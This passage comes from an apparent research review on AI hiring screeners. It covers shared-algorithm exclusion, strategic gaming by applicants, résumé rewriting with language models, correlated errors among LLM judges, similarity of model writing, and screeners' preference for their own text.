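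That inference is doubtful for screening. A person can normally take only one job but can interview with every employer. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that this difference matters when they discuss film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking would probably leave more actors without an award. Employers can likewise all interview the same applicants, which is why the 20 employers' shared ranking left so many applicants without an interview.

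A fixed pass mark has a similar effect. Hedden and Raghavan agree that if firms hired everyone above a set score, more people would find work under separate algorithms, but they object that this assumes there would be more jobs. The objection does not apply when passing only means that a recruiter reads the application. If four employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the pymetrics average, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by every employer under independent decisions, compared with 42% under a shared model.

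The pymetrics models were not identical, but Bommasani and colleagues still found more systemic exclusion than the independence baseline predicts. They consider it very likely that employers rejected the people the software did not recommend, since each position received an average of 2,404 applications. But they have no data on final hires, so they cannot show whether sharing a vendor left more people out of work.

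Hedden and Raghavan mention in a footnote that firms may also fill fewer jobs because they pursue the same candidates, as happens in Baek and colleagues' model. More people then go without work. Without evidence, Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect a large effect on unemployment, and they call for studies of markets that move towards or away from a shared algorithm.

### Excluding a whole group

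Sharing an algorithm might also make it more likely that every member of some race or gender goes without a job. Suppose 100 candidates, ten of them from one group, apply to 90 firms with one job each. If the firms share a ranking that puts those ten people at the bottom, none of the ten gets a job. With separate rankings, all ten could still be rejected without every firm putting them at the bottom. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate can be second on every list and still not get a job if each firm has a different favourite.

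If the rankings are random, any given ten people have about a 1 in 17 trillion chance of being the ones left out under either system. Other assumptions favour one system or the other. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut out a whole group, while separate ones might not. If no algorithm does this, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but separate ones still could by coincidence. Hedden and Raghavan find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when there is only one algorithm.

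Their comparison covers only the complete exclusion of a group. Employers can also hire members of a group at half the usual rate, and the argument does not show whether sharing an algorithm makes that more or less likely.

### Chances and lotteries

A fixed shared ranking gives each applicant either no chance of a job or a guaranteed one, whereas separate rankings may give most people a chance in between. This difference could matter for fairness. In the philosopher John Broome's theory, people can have claims to a scarce good, based for example on need or merit. If two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances. If one person's claim is slightly weaker, Broome finds it implausible that that person should have no chance at all, and proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

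Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to jobs. They add that a score is only an uncertain estimate of someone's claim to a job, so if employers always take the top scorers, the same mistakes affect the same people.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms need not involve any chance, because if each one is fixed and the firms hire in a settled order, the outcome is fixed too. They add that a shared algorithm can include randomness. They also doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery, since fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Jain and colleagues partly accept this last reply. They cite the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that a weighted lottery could be very unfair if someone with a tiny claim beat someone with an overwhelming one, and they suggest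 holding lotteries only among people near the cutoff.

The third reply grants Broome's theory but argues that separate algorithms can be less fair than a shared one. Suppose two candidates should have 90% and 10% chances of getting a job. A shared ranking that guarantees the job to the stronger candidate misses each of these figures by 10 percentage points, while separate rankings that give the candidates equal chances miss by 40. This result depends on the separate rankings being so poor. If they gave the stronger candidate an 85% chance, they would be closer to the ideal than the shared ranking. So separate algorithms are not automatically fairer, but this does not answer Creel, who favors deliberate randomness over a collection of different fixed algorithms.

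### The same people year after year

Going without a job once is less serious than going without one every year. To compare the two systems over time, Hedden and Raghavan imagine that all jobs last one year and that everyone then applies again. If firms shared a ranking that never changed, the same people would be left without jobs every year. With separate rankings, someone else could get a job if the firms hired in a different order.

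Hedden and Raghavan argue, however, that any good algorithm will update its rankings, and that these updates may be more likely to change who is left out when firms share an algorithm. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B is left out again. With a shared ranking, a change in who is at the bottom always changes who is left out. Separate algorithms may also be more accurate collectively, and an accurate system will tend to choose mostly the same people each year. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing an algorithm could make outcomes more persistent, but they think it could also make them less persistent.

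Their example leaves out the effect of unemployment on the next application. They expect a good algorithm to consider recent job performance, which someone without a job cannot show. Each rejection also lengthens the gap in that person's employment. Jain and colleagues describe how one negative judgment can lead to others in this way. Separate algorithms could penalise the same gaps, but a shared algorithm makes it less likely that some employer will overlook them.

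Some real systems also update slowly. If an applicant applied for another pymetrics-screened job within 330 days, the vendor reused their earlier game results, so a rejected applicant could not practise and do better at the next employer during that time. Hedden and Raghavan consider a market in which firms pass on applicants' scores, but argue that a monoculture would be more attractive if it responded to things people can change, such as education. Pymetrics was closer to the market with shared scores, because it reused results for most of a year.

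Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that employers learn only about the people they hire. They simulated firms that hired from the same 100 candidates over 200 rounds and always chose whoever looked best. Firms that started with identical information made worse hires than firms that started with separate information, and even someone who had all the firms' data at the end would have misjudged more of the candidates. If every firm happens to start with the same bad impression of a good candidate, none of them may ever hire that person and discover the mistake. Firms that pooled all their separate information at the start made the best hires of all.

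## Models of applicants who write for an AI screener

In some models, applicants respond to the screener by changing how they appear to it, and in a few, they have AI writing tools of unequal quality. Most of these models include only one employer, so they don't show what happens when many employers share a screener.

### Responding to a known rule

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their observable features once they know the rule that will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. After seeing the rule, the Contestant can alter the features the Jury will observe, at a cost. The Jury wants to judge people by their original features, while the Contestant wants to be accepted and keep that cost low.

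In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In a simple case, the school can solve the problem by requiring more books. Suppose it wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and every family would pay up to the price of 50 books for a place. The school can then require 150. Families with more than 100 books will buy enough to reach 150, and no other family will find it worthwhile. The school admits the right children, although many families have wasted money on books.

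Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. With arbitrary costs, finding even a roughly optimal rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. They also doubt that employers or schools can rely on keeping the rule secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

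Raising the cutoff works here because the school knows what books cost and every family pays the same price. With language models, rewriting an application takes almost no money or effort, and some applicants have better models than others.

### Gaming one screener or all of them

Employers may want to encourage some responses to a rule, such as preparing for an interview by learning the material rather than memorising answers found online. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who divides limited effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results, such as test scores, and cannot tell which activity produced them.

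In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the test and homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5, so the student studies.

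Gaming therefore works best against a single evaluation, but adding evaluations helps only if gaming is not too easy. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would raise the scores as much as an hour of studying. The student would have 12 minutes left to raise the grade further, so no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to encouraging the intended effort. When it is impossible, the evaluator can encourage that effort by grading on a weighted sum of the scores.

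Hedden and Raghavan consider whether gaming counts against monoculture, since a shared screener gives every applicant the same target. They reply that applicants can also game a polyculture, in which employers use different screeners. Suppose there are ten such employers, and an applicant can either gain 3 points at one of them by gaming or gain 2 points at all of them by improving. Someone who is 3 points short of every cutoff gets one offer by gaming and none by improving.

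The proposed remedy is to combine the ten screeners into one that gives each applicant the average of the ten scores. Gaming one component then adds only 0.3 points to the average, while improving still adds 2. So the arrangement that best discourages gaming is a monoculture built from many different screeners.

Averaging works only if each trick raises the scores of just a few screeners. If all ten share a preference for certain writer models, a single rewrite can raise every score. If a rewrite adds 3 points to each score, and the same effort spent on real improvement would add 2, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result implies that no way of combining the scores could make improvement the better use of that effort. Averaging therefore weakens the effect of self-preference, because each screener favours different text, but not that of a shared preference. In practice, an applicant can do both,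 since a rewrite takes minutes, so the greater danger may be that employers can no longer tell who has improved.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a move to monoculture changes which applicants benefit from extra effort. They imagine that half of US colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, both admissions tests. A student with time to prepare for both can apply to every college, while others can apply to only half. If every college accepts either test, preparing for both helps much less. An applicant who writes a separate version of a letter for each kind of screener is like the student who takes both tests, although applicants seldom know which screener an employer uses. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that such considerations give no compelling reason to prefer polyculture.

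Being able to game the hiring process easily can also discourage people from acquiring skills. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models academics who choose between studying their field deeply and using AI to produce papers without understanding it. Recruiters see how many papers an applicant has and whether the applicant passed an interview. People who understand their field always pass, and others sometimes pass by luck.

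If papers alone are enough to justify hiring someone, nobody studies deeply. If they are not, in one possible equilibrium nobody studies deeply or is hired. Recruiters reject everyone because they learn nothing from a pass, and applicants don't study because they would be rejected anyway. Better equilibria can exist under the same conditions, but the strongest applicants will study only if enough of those who don't study fail the interview. If the effort of deep study offsets 30% of the job's value to them, at least 30% of applicants who lack understanding must fail.

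### Applicants with unequal writer models

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of hiring in which applicants can rewrite their résumés for free but have different language models. The researchers first had eight models improve résumés from 50 people qualified for a job and 50 who were not, then scored the results with Resume Matcher, a program that compares a résumé's wording with the job posting's. For a product manager's job, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of unqualified people's résumés to the level of qualified people's unedited ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, which were cheaper, made little difference on average. Some résumés scored worse after a rewrite, and a second pass through the same model changed little. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the theory assumes only that some applicants have better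 models than others.

In the theory, a résumé has fundamental features, such as years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary. A writer model replaces only the style features, using a random draw that depends only on the model. Each applicant submits either the original or the rewritten résumé, whichever would score higher. Two groups of applicants are equally qualified, but one has a better writer model. The employer cannot tell which group an applicant belongs to or whether a model wrote the résumé. The employer chooses the lowest cutoff score that lets no unqualified applicant through.

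Cohen and colleagues prove that the group with the better model does at least as well with any given résumé. The employer loses too, because it has to set the cutoff above any score an unqualified applicant could reach with the better model, and qualified applicants with the worse model may then score below that cutoff.

They propose that the employer run every submitted résumé through a language model of its own and count the higher of the two scores. This gives each applicant two "tickets". Suppose a résumé is below the cutoff as first written. The better writer model has a 60% chance of lifting it over the cutoff and the worse one has a 20% chance. If the employer's rewrite has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the employer rejects the applicant only when both attempts fail:

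| Applicant's writer model | Accepted with one ticket | Accepted with two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 60% | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% |
| Worse | 20% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% |
| Gap | 40 points | 20 points |

The second ticket, the employer's own rewrite of the résumé, multiplies the gap between the groups by the chance that this rewrite fails. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the employer can keep the same cutoff, the gap never grows and neither group's qualified applicants become less likely to be accepted. The cutoff can stay the same if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants have, because the rewrite then cannot raise an unqualified résumé any higher than applicants already could. A better model might let unqualified people through and force the employer to raise the cutoff, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

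The employer could also rewrite each résumé many times. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap then shrinks exponentially towards zero, and in the example three rewrites would reduce it to 5 points. But this theorem requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the applicants' best, while their simplest condition for keeping the cutoff requires it to be no better, so an employer can be sure of meeting both only with a model of equal quality. The example also treats each rewrite as independent of the last, which is optimistic because a second pass changed the real résumés little.

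Cohen and colleagues tested two tickets on 520 résumés from designers and project managers, giving a random half of the applicants GPT-4o. When the other half had no model, the second ticket raised the share of qualified designers accepted from 22% to 38% and cut the gap between the two halves from 27 percentage points to 1. For project managers, the share rose only from 11% to 14% and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the other half had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, there was little or no gap even without the second ticket.

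Their theory ranks writer models by quality in one order that applies to every screener. But if screeners prefer their own text, the best writer model depends on which screener the employer uses. An employer could cancel the advantage of using that model by rewriting every résumé with it. That might, however, make the résumés harder to tell apart, since Cohen and colleagues found that the newer, more expensive models made résumés more alike.

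### Unequal skill at using AI

People with the same language model may also differ in how well they use it. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer that sees applicants' credentials and work history and asks for a report, such as a cover letter, about qualities it cannot observe. Applicants can exaggerate, and this is easier for those with more of what Qian and Yu call manipulation ability, which has no value to the employer.

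Qian and Yu prove that as manipulation ability varies more among people with the same credentials, the benefit of using the reports falls to zero under any screening rule, however complicated. The best rule approaches choosing people on credentials alone, which they call "strategic feature collapse". The collapse need not happen if manipulation ability rises equally for everyone.

Suppose, for example, that hidden quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each applicant can exaggerate it by a limited number of points. If everyone's limit is between 100 and 101 points, the employer can set the bar at 109, and everyone who clears it has a quality of at least 8. If the limits are instead spread evenly from 1 to 101 points, 55% of the best applicants clear a bar of 56, but so do 45% of the worst.

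Even then, a very high bar is informative. Nobody with a quality of 0 can clear a bar just above 101, but almost 10% of people with a quality of 10 can. Qian and Yu therefore suggest admitting people with the best credentials without a report and letting some of the others try to meet a demanding requirement. As manipulation ability varies more between people, this policy recovers nearly all the benefit that reports can still provide, but it fills only a small share of the places.

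An employer that ignores the burden on applicants may keep asking for reports that no longer affect whom it hires. In one of Qian and Yu's cases, the burden of producing these reports is almost as great as the job's value to applicants. Their results assume that, among people with the same credentials, the ability to manipulate reports is unrelated to hidden quality. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps less able writers most, which could make this assumption false.

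### An illustration with two applicants and ten employers

In an invented example, the same AI screener scores two applicants, A with an ability of 10 and B with an ability of 9. Each applicant's score equals their ability, plus 2 points if they use the writer model that matches the screener. B wins 11 to 10 if only B uses that model, but A, the more able applicant, wins 12 to 11 if both use it.

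Now suppose the writer model also makes their applications more alike, so the visible gap between them shrinks from 1 point to 0.3 when both use it. Each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that a screener prefers A is Φ(gap ÷ 1.41), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This chance falls from about 76% with a gap of 1 to 58% with a gap of 0.3.

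If ten employers each choose one of the two to interview, the chance that all ten choose B depends on how far they share the same errors:

| Errors in the ten employers' scores | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 24% | 42% |
| Half of the variance shared | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Independent | 0.00006% | 0.02% |

With a gap of 0.3, an average of 4.2 of the ten employers make the wrong choice, whether or not they share errors. Convergence in writing raises the error rate, and shared screening makes employers more likely to repeat the same error. Even when only half of the variance is shared, A loses at all ten employers about 350 times as often as when the errors are independent.

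A shared preference can have a similar effect even if the random errors are independent. If only B uses the favoured writer model and the applications do not converge, A is 1 point behind B at every employer. All ten employers then choose B about 6% of the time, compared with less than once in a million if neither applicant uses the model.

These figures assume that the screener's errors stay the same size when the gap narrows. If some errors come from differences in style, a writer model that makes applications more alike may reduce both the gap and the errors. If the standard deviation of the errors also fell from 1 to 0.3, the screener would prefer A 76% of the time, as before, because the gap matters only relative to the size of the errors. Employers that also use a CV, a work sample or an interview may restore some of the gap.

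If the employers were filling jobs instead of choosing whom to interview, B could take only one job, and the other employers could offer theirs to A. Employers might also avoid applicants whom many rivals are pursuing, as firms do in the model by Baek and colleagues.

Writer models might even widen the visible gap between candidates. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce screening mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with non-experts'. In the paper's experiments on hiring and start-up investing, access to ChatGPT lowered screening accuracy by 4–9% overall but raised it among people from non-English-speaking countries. If A is the better candidate but writes poorly in English, a writer model could make A's advantage easier to see.

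## Tests of how alike language models are as judges and as writers

In the example of two applicants and ten employers, the less able applicant's chance of winning at all ten employers depended on how much the screeners' errors overlapped. Researchers have measured this overlap in real language models by giving many of them the same exam questions, résumés and candidate profiles. Others have given many models the same writing task and compared the results. Each test covers only one side of the market, since the judging tests don't account for which model an applicant used to write and the writing tests include no employer.

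### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The multiple-choice questions came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

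| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is rarely true. Suppose 75% of errors on a four-option question fall on one plausible answer and the rest divide evenly between the other two. Two models choosing independently would then agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. The leaderboard results therefore do not prove that models inherited the same flaws from shared training. The cause matters less to applicants, who will face the same mistake at every employer if every screener is prone to it.

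On Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even when they were unrelated. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, compared with 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

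When two models are both wrong, better models may be more likely to give the same wrong answer, yet still share fewer errors in total. If two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they share an error on 15% of all questions. If two strong models are both wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share an error on 8%. In hiring, better screeners might therefore misjudge fewer applicants, but an applicant misjudged by one employer's screener would be more likely to be misjudged in the same way by the next employer's.

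### Twenty models scoring the same résumés

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well each of 60 real résumés fitted each of 30 real job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's score and their rating as the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company, so an employer that avoids its rivals' vendor may gain little independence from their errors.

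Part of that correlation comes from errors in the human ratings. If a rater undervalues a candidate, every model that judges the candidate fairly appears to err in the same direction. Even if all the errors were independent, the measured correlation between two models' errors would be 0.5 if the rater's errors were as large as the models'. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that judging a candidate's fit is subjective, and the correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.73.

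The researchers then simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the 60 applicants for the same job description. In the earlier example of 20 employers with the same numbers, independent choices left 0.3% of applicants without an interview, and a single shared ranking left 75%. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The result would be the same if the 20 firms shared between five and six independent rankings. Exclusion was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when each used some company's latest model, but the differences were small compared with the effect of sharing one model.

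Many of the excluded applicants may have deserved rejection. The résumés came equally from three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. Each simulated market had only one job description, so 40 of its 60 applicants came from a different field than the job. The 20% figure shows that the models agree far more than independent judges would, but it does not measure how often they agree on a mistake.

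### Simulated job markets

Kim and colleagues tested Peng and Garg's predictions about shared screeners by simulating markets in which 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. Firms could keep making offers until they filled their jobs. The researchers used a smaller market of 15 firms and 30 applicants, for which they had human ratings, to examine who made the best hires.

Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, because applicants with the highest human ratings were then less likely to get jobs. Firms did best when each used one of the latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

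However, that comparison favours the latest models, because the random choices included old and weak ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for the five latest models. The simulation therefore shows that good screeners beat a mixture of good and bad ones, but not whether firms would do better still with screeners that were equally good but less alike. All 20 models also date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much more capable.

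Applicants who got jobs did best under a single shared model, ending up on average at firms they liked more, as Peng and Garg predict. This result leaves out applicants who were not hired. It also weakened when applicants' preferences came from a language model instead of being random. Applicants then tended to want the same firms, and those who got jobs generally ended up at firms they liked less.

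Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about 7 times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. More applications still helped when firms shared a model because a person who applies to one firm gets nothing if a higher-ranked applicant takes the job. In markets with several different models, the advantage fell in between.

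### Before and after post-training

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigated at what stage of development models come to agree. It tested ten open models from ten organisations, each in two versions. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the other had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

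The design resembles a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one feature. Each model was given a vacancy and two short candidate profiles and chose one person to interview. The researchers built the profiles from job titles, skills and degrees typical of 76 occupations, most of which require a bachelor's degree. They produced eight versions of one profile in each pair, varying the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman and the graduation year to suggest an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the order of the candidates reversed half the time. The callback rate is the share of those trials in which the model chose that candidate.

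Bone and colleagues count a candidate as systemically excluded if their callback rate is below 0.5 in at least nine of the ten models. If each model independently had an even chance of giving a candidate a rate below 0.5, about 1% of candidates would meet this test (11 of the 1,024 possible combinations). If all the models always made the same choice, about 50% would, because one candidate in every pair has to lose. The actual rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% after post-training.

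| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

These rates measure how often models agree about a pair of candidates. They do not predict how many job seekers would be rejected by every employer, because each model in the experiment compared a candidate with the same single rival, while a real applicant competes with many people, who differ from one employer to the next.

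The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the question. When Bone and colleagues asked models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, the rate for different groups ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% in base models and from 47% to 55% in post-trained ones. With both methods, the rate rose greatly after post-training and the differences between groups mainly followed age.

### Agreement on merit and agreement on bias

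Bone and colleagues measured agreement on demographic bias separately from all other agreement. For bias, they recorded how much a model's callback rate differed from its rate for a young white man with the same profile, and compared the pattern of differences across models. For everything else, they removed the effect of race, gender and age by averaging each candidate's callback rate over all eight versions of the profile, then compared those averages across models. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models by 0.092 for bias and by 0.377 for everything else.

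The researchers conclude that most of the extra agreement probably arises because post-trained models are better at recognising qualifications. How closely a candidate's job title, skills and degree matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates among base models and 16.5% among post-trained ones. Race, gender and age explained about 1.5% in both groups.

Even so, the increase of 0.377 may not all reflect agreement on merit. These measures of qualification did not explain most of the variation in callback rates. If several models shared an unfounded preference for certain universities, that would also count as part of "everything else". The experiment isolates the effect of demographic bias, but it cannot show how much of the remaining agreement comes from merit and how much from other shared errors.

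Qualifications also had almost no effect on the choices of some base models. With IBM's Granite 4, a better match in skills made practically no difference before post-training and a large difference afterwards. Employers would have little reason to screen with a model like that. Base models are therefore useful for finding where agreement begins, but they are not a realistic alternative for firms that want more varied screeners.

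Post-training most consistently added bias against older candidates. Relative to base models, it lowered their callback rate by 3.6 percentage points compared with younger candidates, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. A modest penalty can have this effect when models otherwise agree, because it pushes the same borderline candidates below 0.5 in nearly all of them.

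Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal depends on the measure. The gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 percentage points to 9.5. But the ratio between those rates fell from almost three to less than two, because exclusion rose for every group.

Changes in racial and gender bias were smaller and came largely from a few models. After post-training, models on average slightly favoured Black and female candidates. Bone and colleagues contrast the shared age bias with a large US correspondence experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which some employers discriminated against Black applicants much more than others. When employers' prejudices vary, an applicant may find a fairer employer elsewhere, but that is less likely if most employers' screeners penalise the same graduation dates.

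The researchers could also examine separate stages of post-training for one model, Olmo 3 from the research institute AllenAI. Its penalty for older candidates grew from about 5 percentage points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed in later stages. Olmo 3 also improved most at matching candidates' skills to jobs during supervised fine-tuning, so a developer could not simply skip that stage. Different example answers might avoid the age penalty.

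All ten models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single processor, and they read brief lists of facts. Larger commercial screeners that read complete résumés may behave differently. Kim and colleagues used complete résumés and some commercial models but did not vary candidates' age, race or gender.

### How similar different models' writing is

Applicants who use different models to write their applications may still get similar text. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. The tests were listing unusual uses for objects such as a fork, writing a chain of words in which each suggested the next, and naming ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

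The researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then measured the distance between the answers from each pair of participants. A distance of 0 means the embeddings are the same, and a larger distance means the answers have less in common.

| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people |
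|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Word chain | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models were about as original as people when scored one at a time, but their answers tended to resemble each other. Similar phrasing did not explain the resemblance, because the average distance between answers was still lower for the models (0.71) than for people (0.85) when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers in the first test.

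Using models from different companies added almost no variety. On a longer version of the first test, the average distance was 0.441 between Meta's Llama models and 0.445 between models from different companies. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore do little to help an applicant stand out.

Asking for originality helped more. When the researchers told models to be as bold and novel as possible and promised them $200 for the best score, the average distance on the first test rose from 0.46 to 0.58, closing about 40% of the gap with people. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to make models more creative, also found that some prompts produced more novel ideas, but that different models' ideas remained similar to one another.

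### A dispute over the right comparison

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more everyday writing than creativity tests do. It used 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots, such as writing a product description or a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, where 1 means identical embeddings. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

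The researchers compared these figures with those for answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. They describe the comparison as a guide to the scale, since any two answers to the same request will have something in common.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the effect looks much smaller under a stricter comparison. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. Between 20% and 32% of them had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs of answers from the same model in one of the original tests. Some repetition therefore remains after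 the stricter comparison, but the 61% figure measures how often one model repeats itself, not how much different models repeat each other's ideas.

Neither team compared the models with people, who also often call time a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett provide stronger evidence on this point because they had human answers, which they checked against data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common.

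The cause of the similarity is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping training data, or text that other models produced. Post-training may also contribute. Bone and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model's writing less varied. If post-training does contribute, it would make models more alike both as screeners and as writers, but no study has tested both effects on the same models.

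### Similarity between applications

None of these writing tasks included information about a particular person. A cover letter normally describes the applicant's career, and differences between careers should make letters less alike. But letters for the same job answer the same advertisement, which makes them more alike whoever writes them.

The 5,500 letters that Pagan and colleagues generated show both influences. Letters that one model wrote for the same job had an average similarity of 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the model, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for different jobs. All eleven models wrote in a formal style that was hard to read, and all scored near the maximum on an automatic measure of positive tone. Their average letter lengths ranged only from 288 to 370 words, though the instructions asked for 350 to 400.

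The letters still contained some information about the candidates. Almost every model used simpler language for candidates whose CVs fitted the job well than for those with a weaker fit. A screener or recruiter could in principle use this difference to tell candidates apart, even when the letters are equally polished and enthusiastic.

These figures cannot show whether AI has made applications more alike, because Pagan and colleagues had no human-written letters and compared only letters by the same model. They cite a study by Awasthi and colleagues in which feedback from language models made the structure of application materials more uniform. Cohen and colleagues found that newer and more expensive models produced more similar rewrites of résumés, which also suggests that AI makes applications more alike.

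A direct test would compare letters candidates wrote themselves with versions written by several AI models for the same candidates and jobs. It could measure how much similarity the job advertisement causes, how much one model adds when many applicants use it, and how much remains when they use different models.

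## Experiments in which language models judge AI-written applications

In a few experiments, language models both write applications and judge them. These experiments show that changing the model that writes an application can change a screener's decision about the same person. They also suggest that the preferences screeners share matter more than each model's preference for its own text.

### Two summaries of the same person

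Xu and colleagues began with 2,245 résumés from the résumé-building site LiveCareer that people had written before language models were widely used. They changed only the summary at the top, the few sentences in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models each read every résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words.

A model then acted as the screener. It received two summaries of the same person in random order, one it had written and one written by the applicant or another model. It had to name the stronger candidate by answering "A" or "B". It did not see the rest of the résumé or a job description.

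The researchers measured bias as the percentage of pairs in which the screener chose its own text minus the percentage in which it chose the other. An unbiased screener chooses each text half the time and scores 0. A bias of 82 points means that the model chose its own text in about 91% of pairs and the other in about 9%. The score is easy to misread as the percentage of pairs in which the model chose its own text. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) describes the figures as "rates", and Pagan and colleagues write that models favoured their own résumés 67–82% "of the time".

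A model might choose its own summary because it is better written, so Xu and colleagues used a regression to adjust for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. In the regression, β measures the preference that remains when two summaries are equal on all these features. The odds that the model chooses its own text are then e^β to 1. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives odds of about 10 to 1, or 91 choices in 100.

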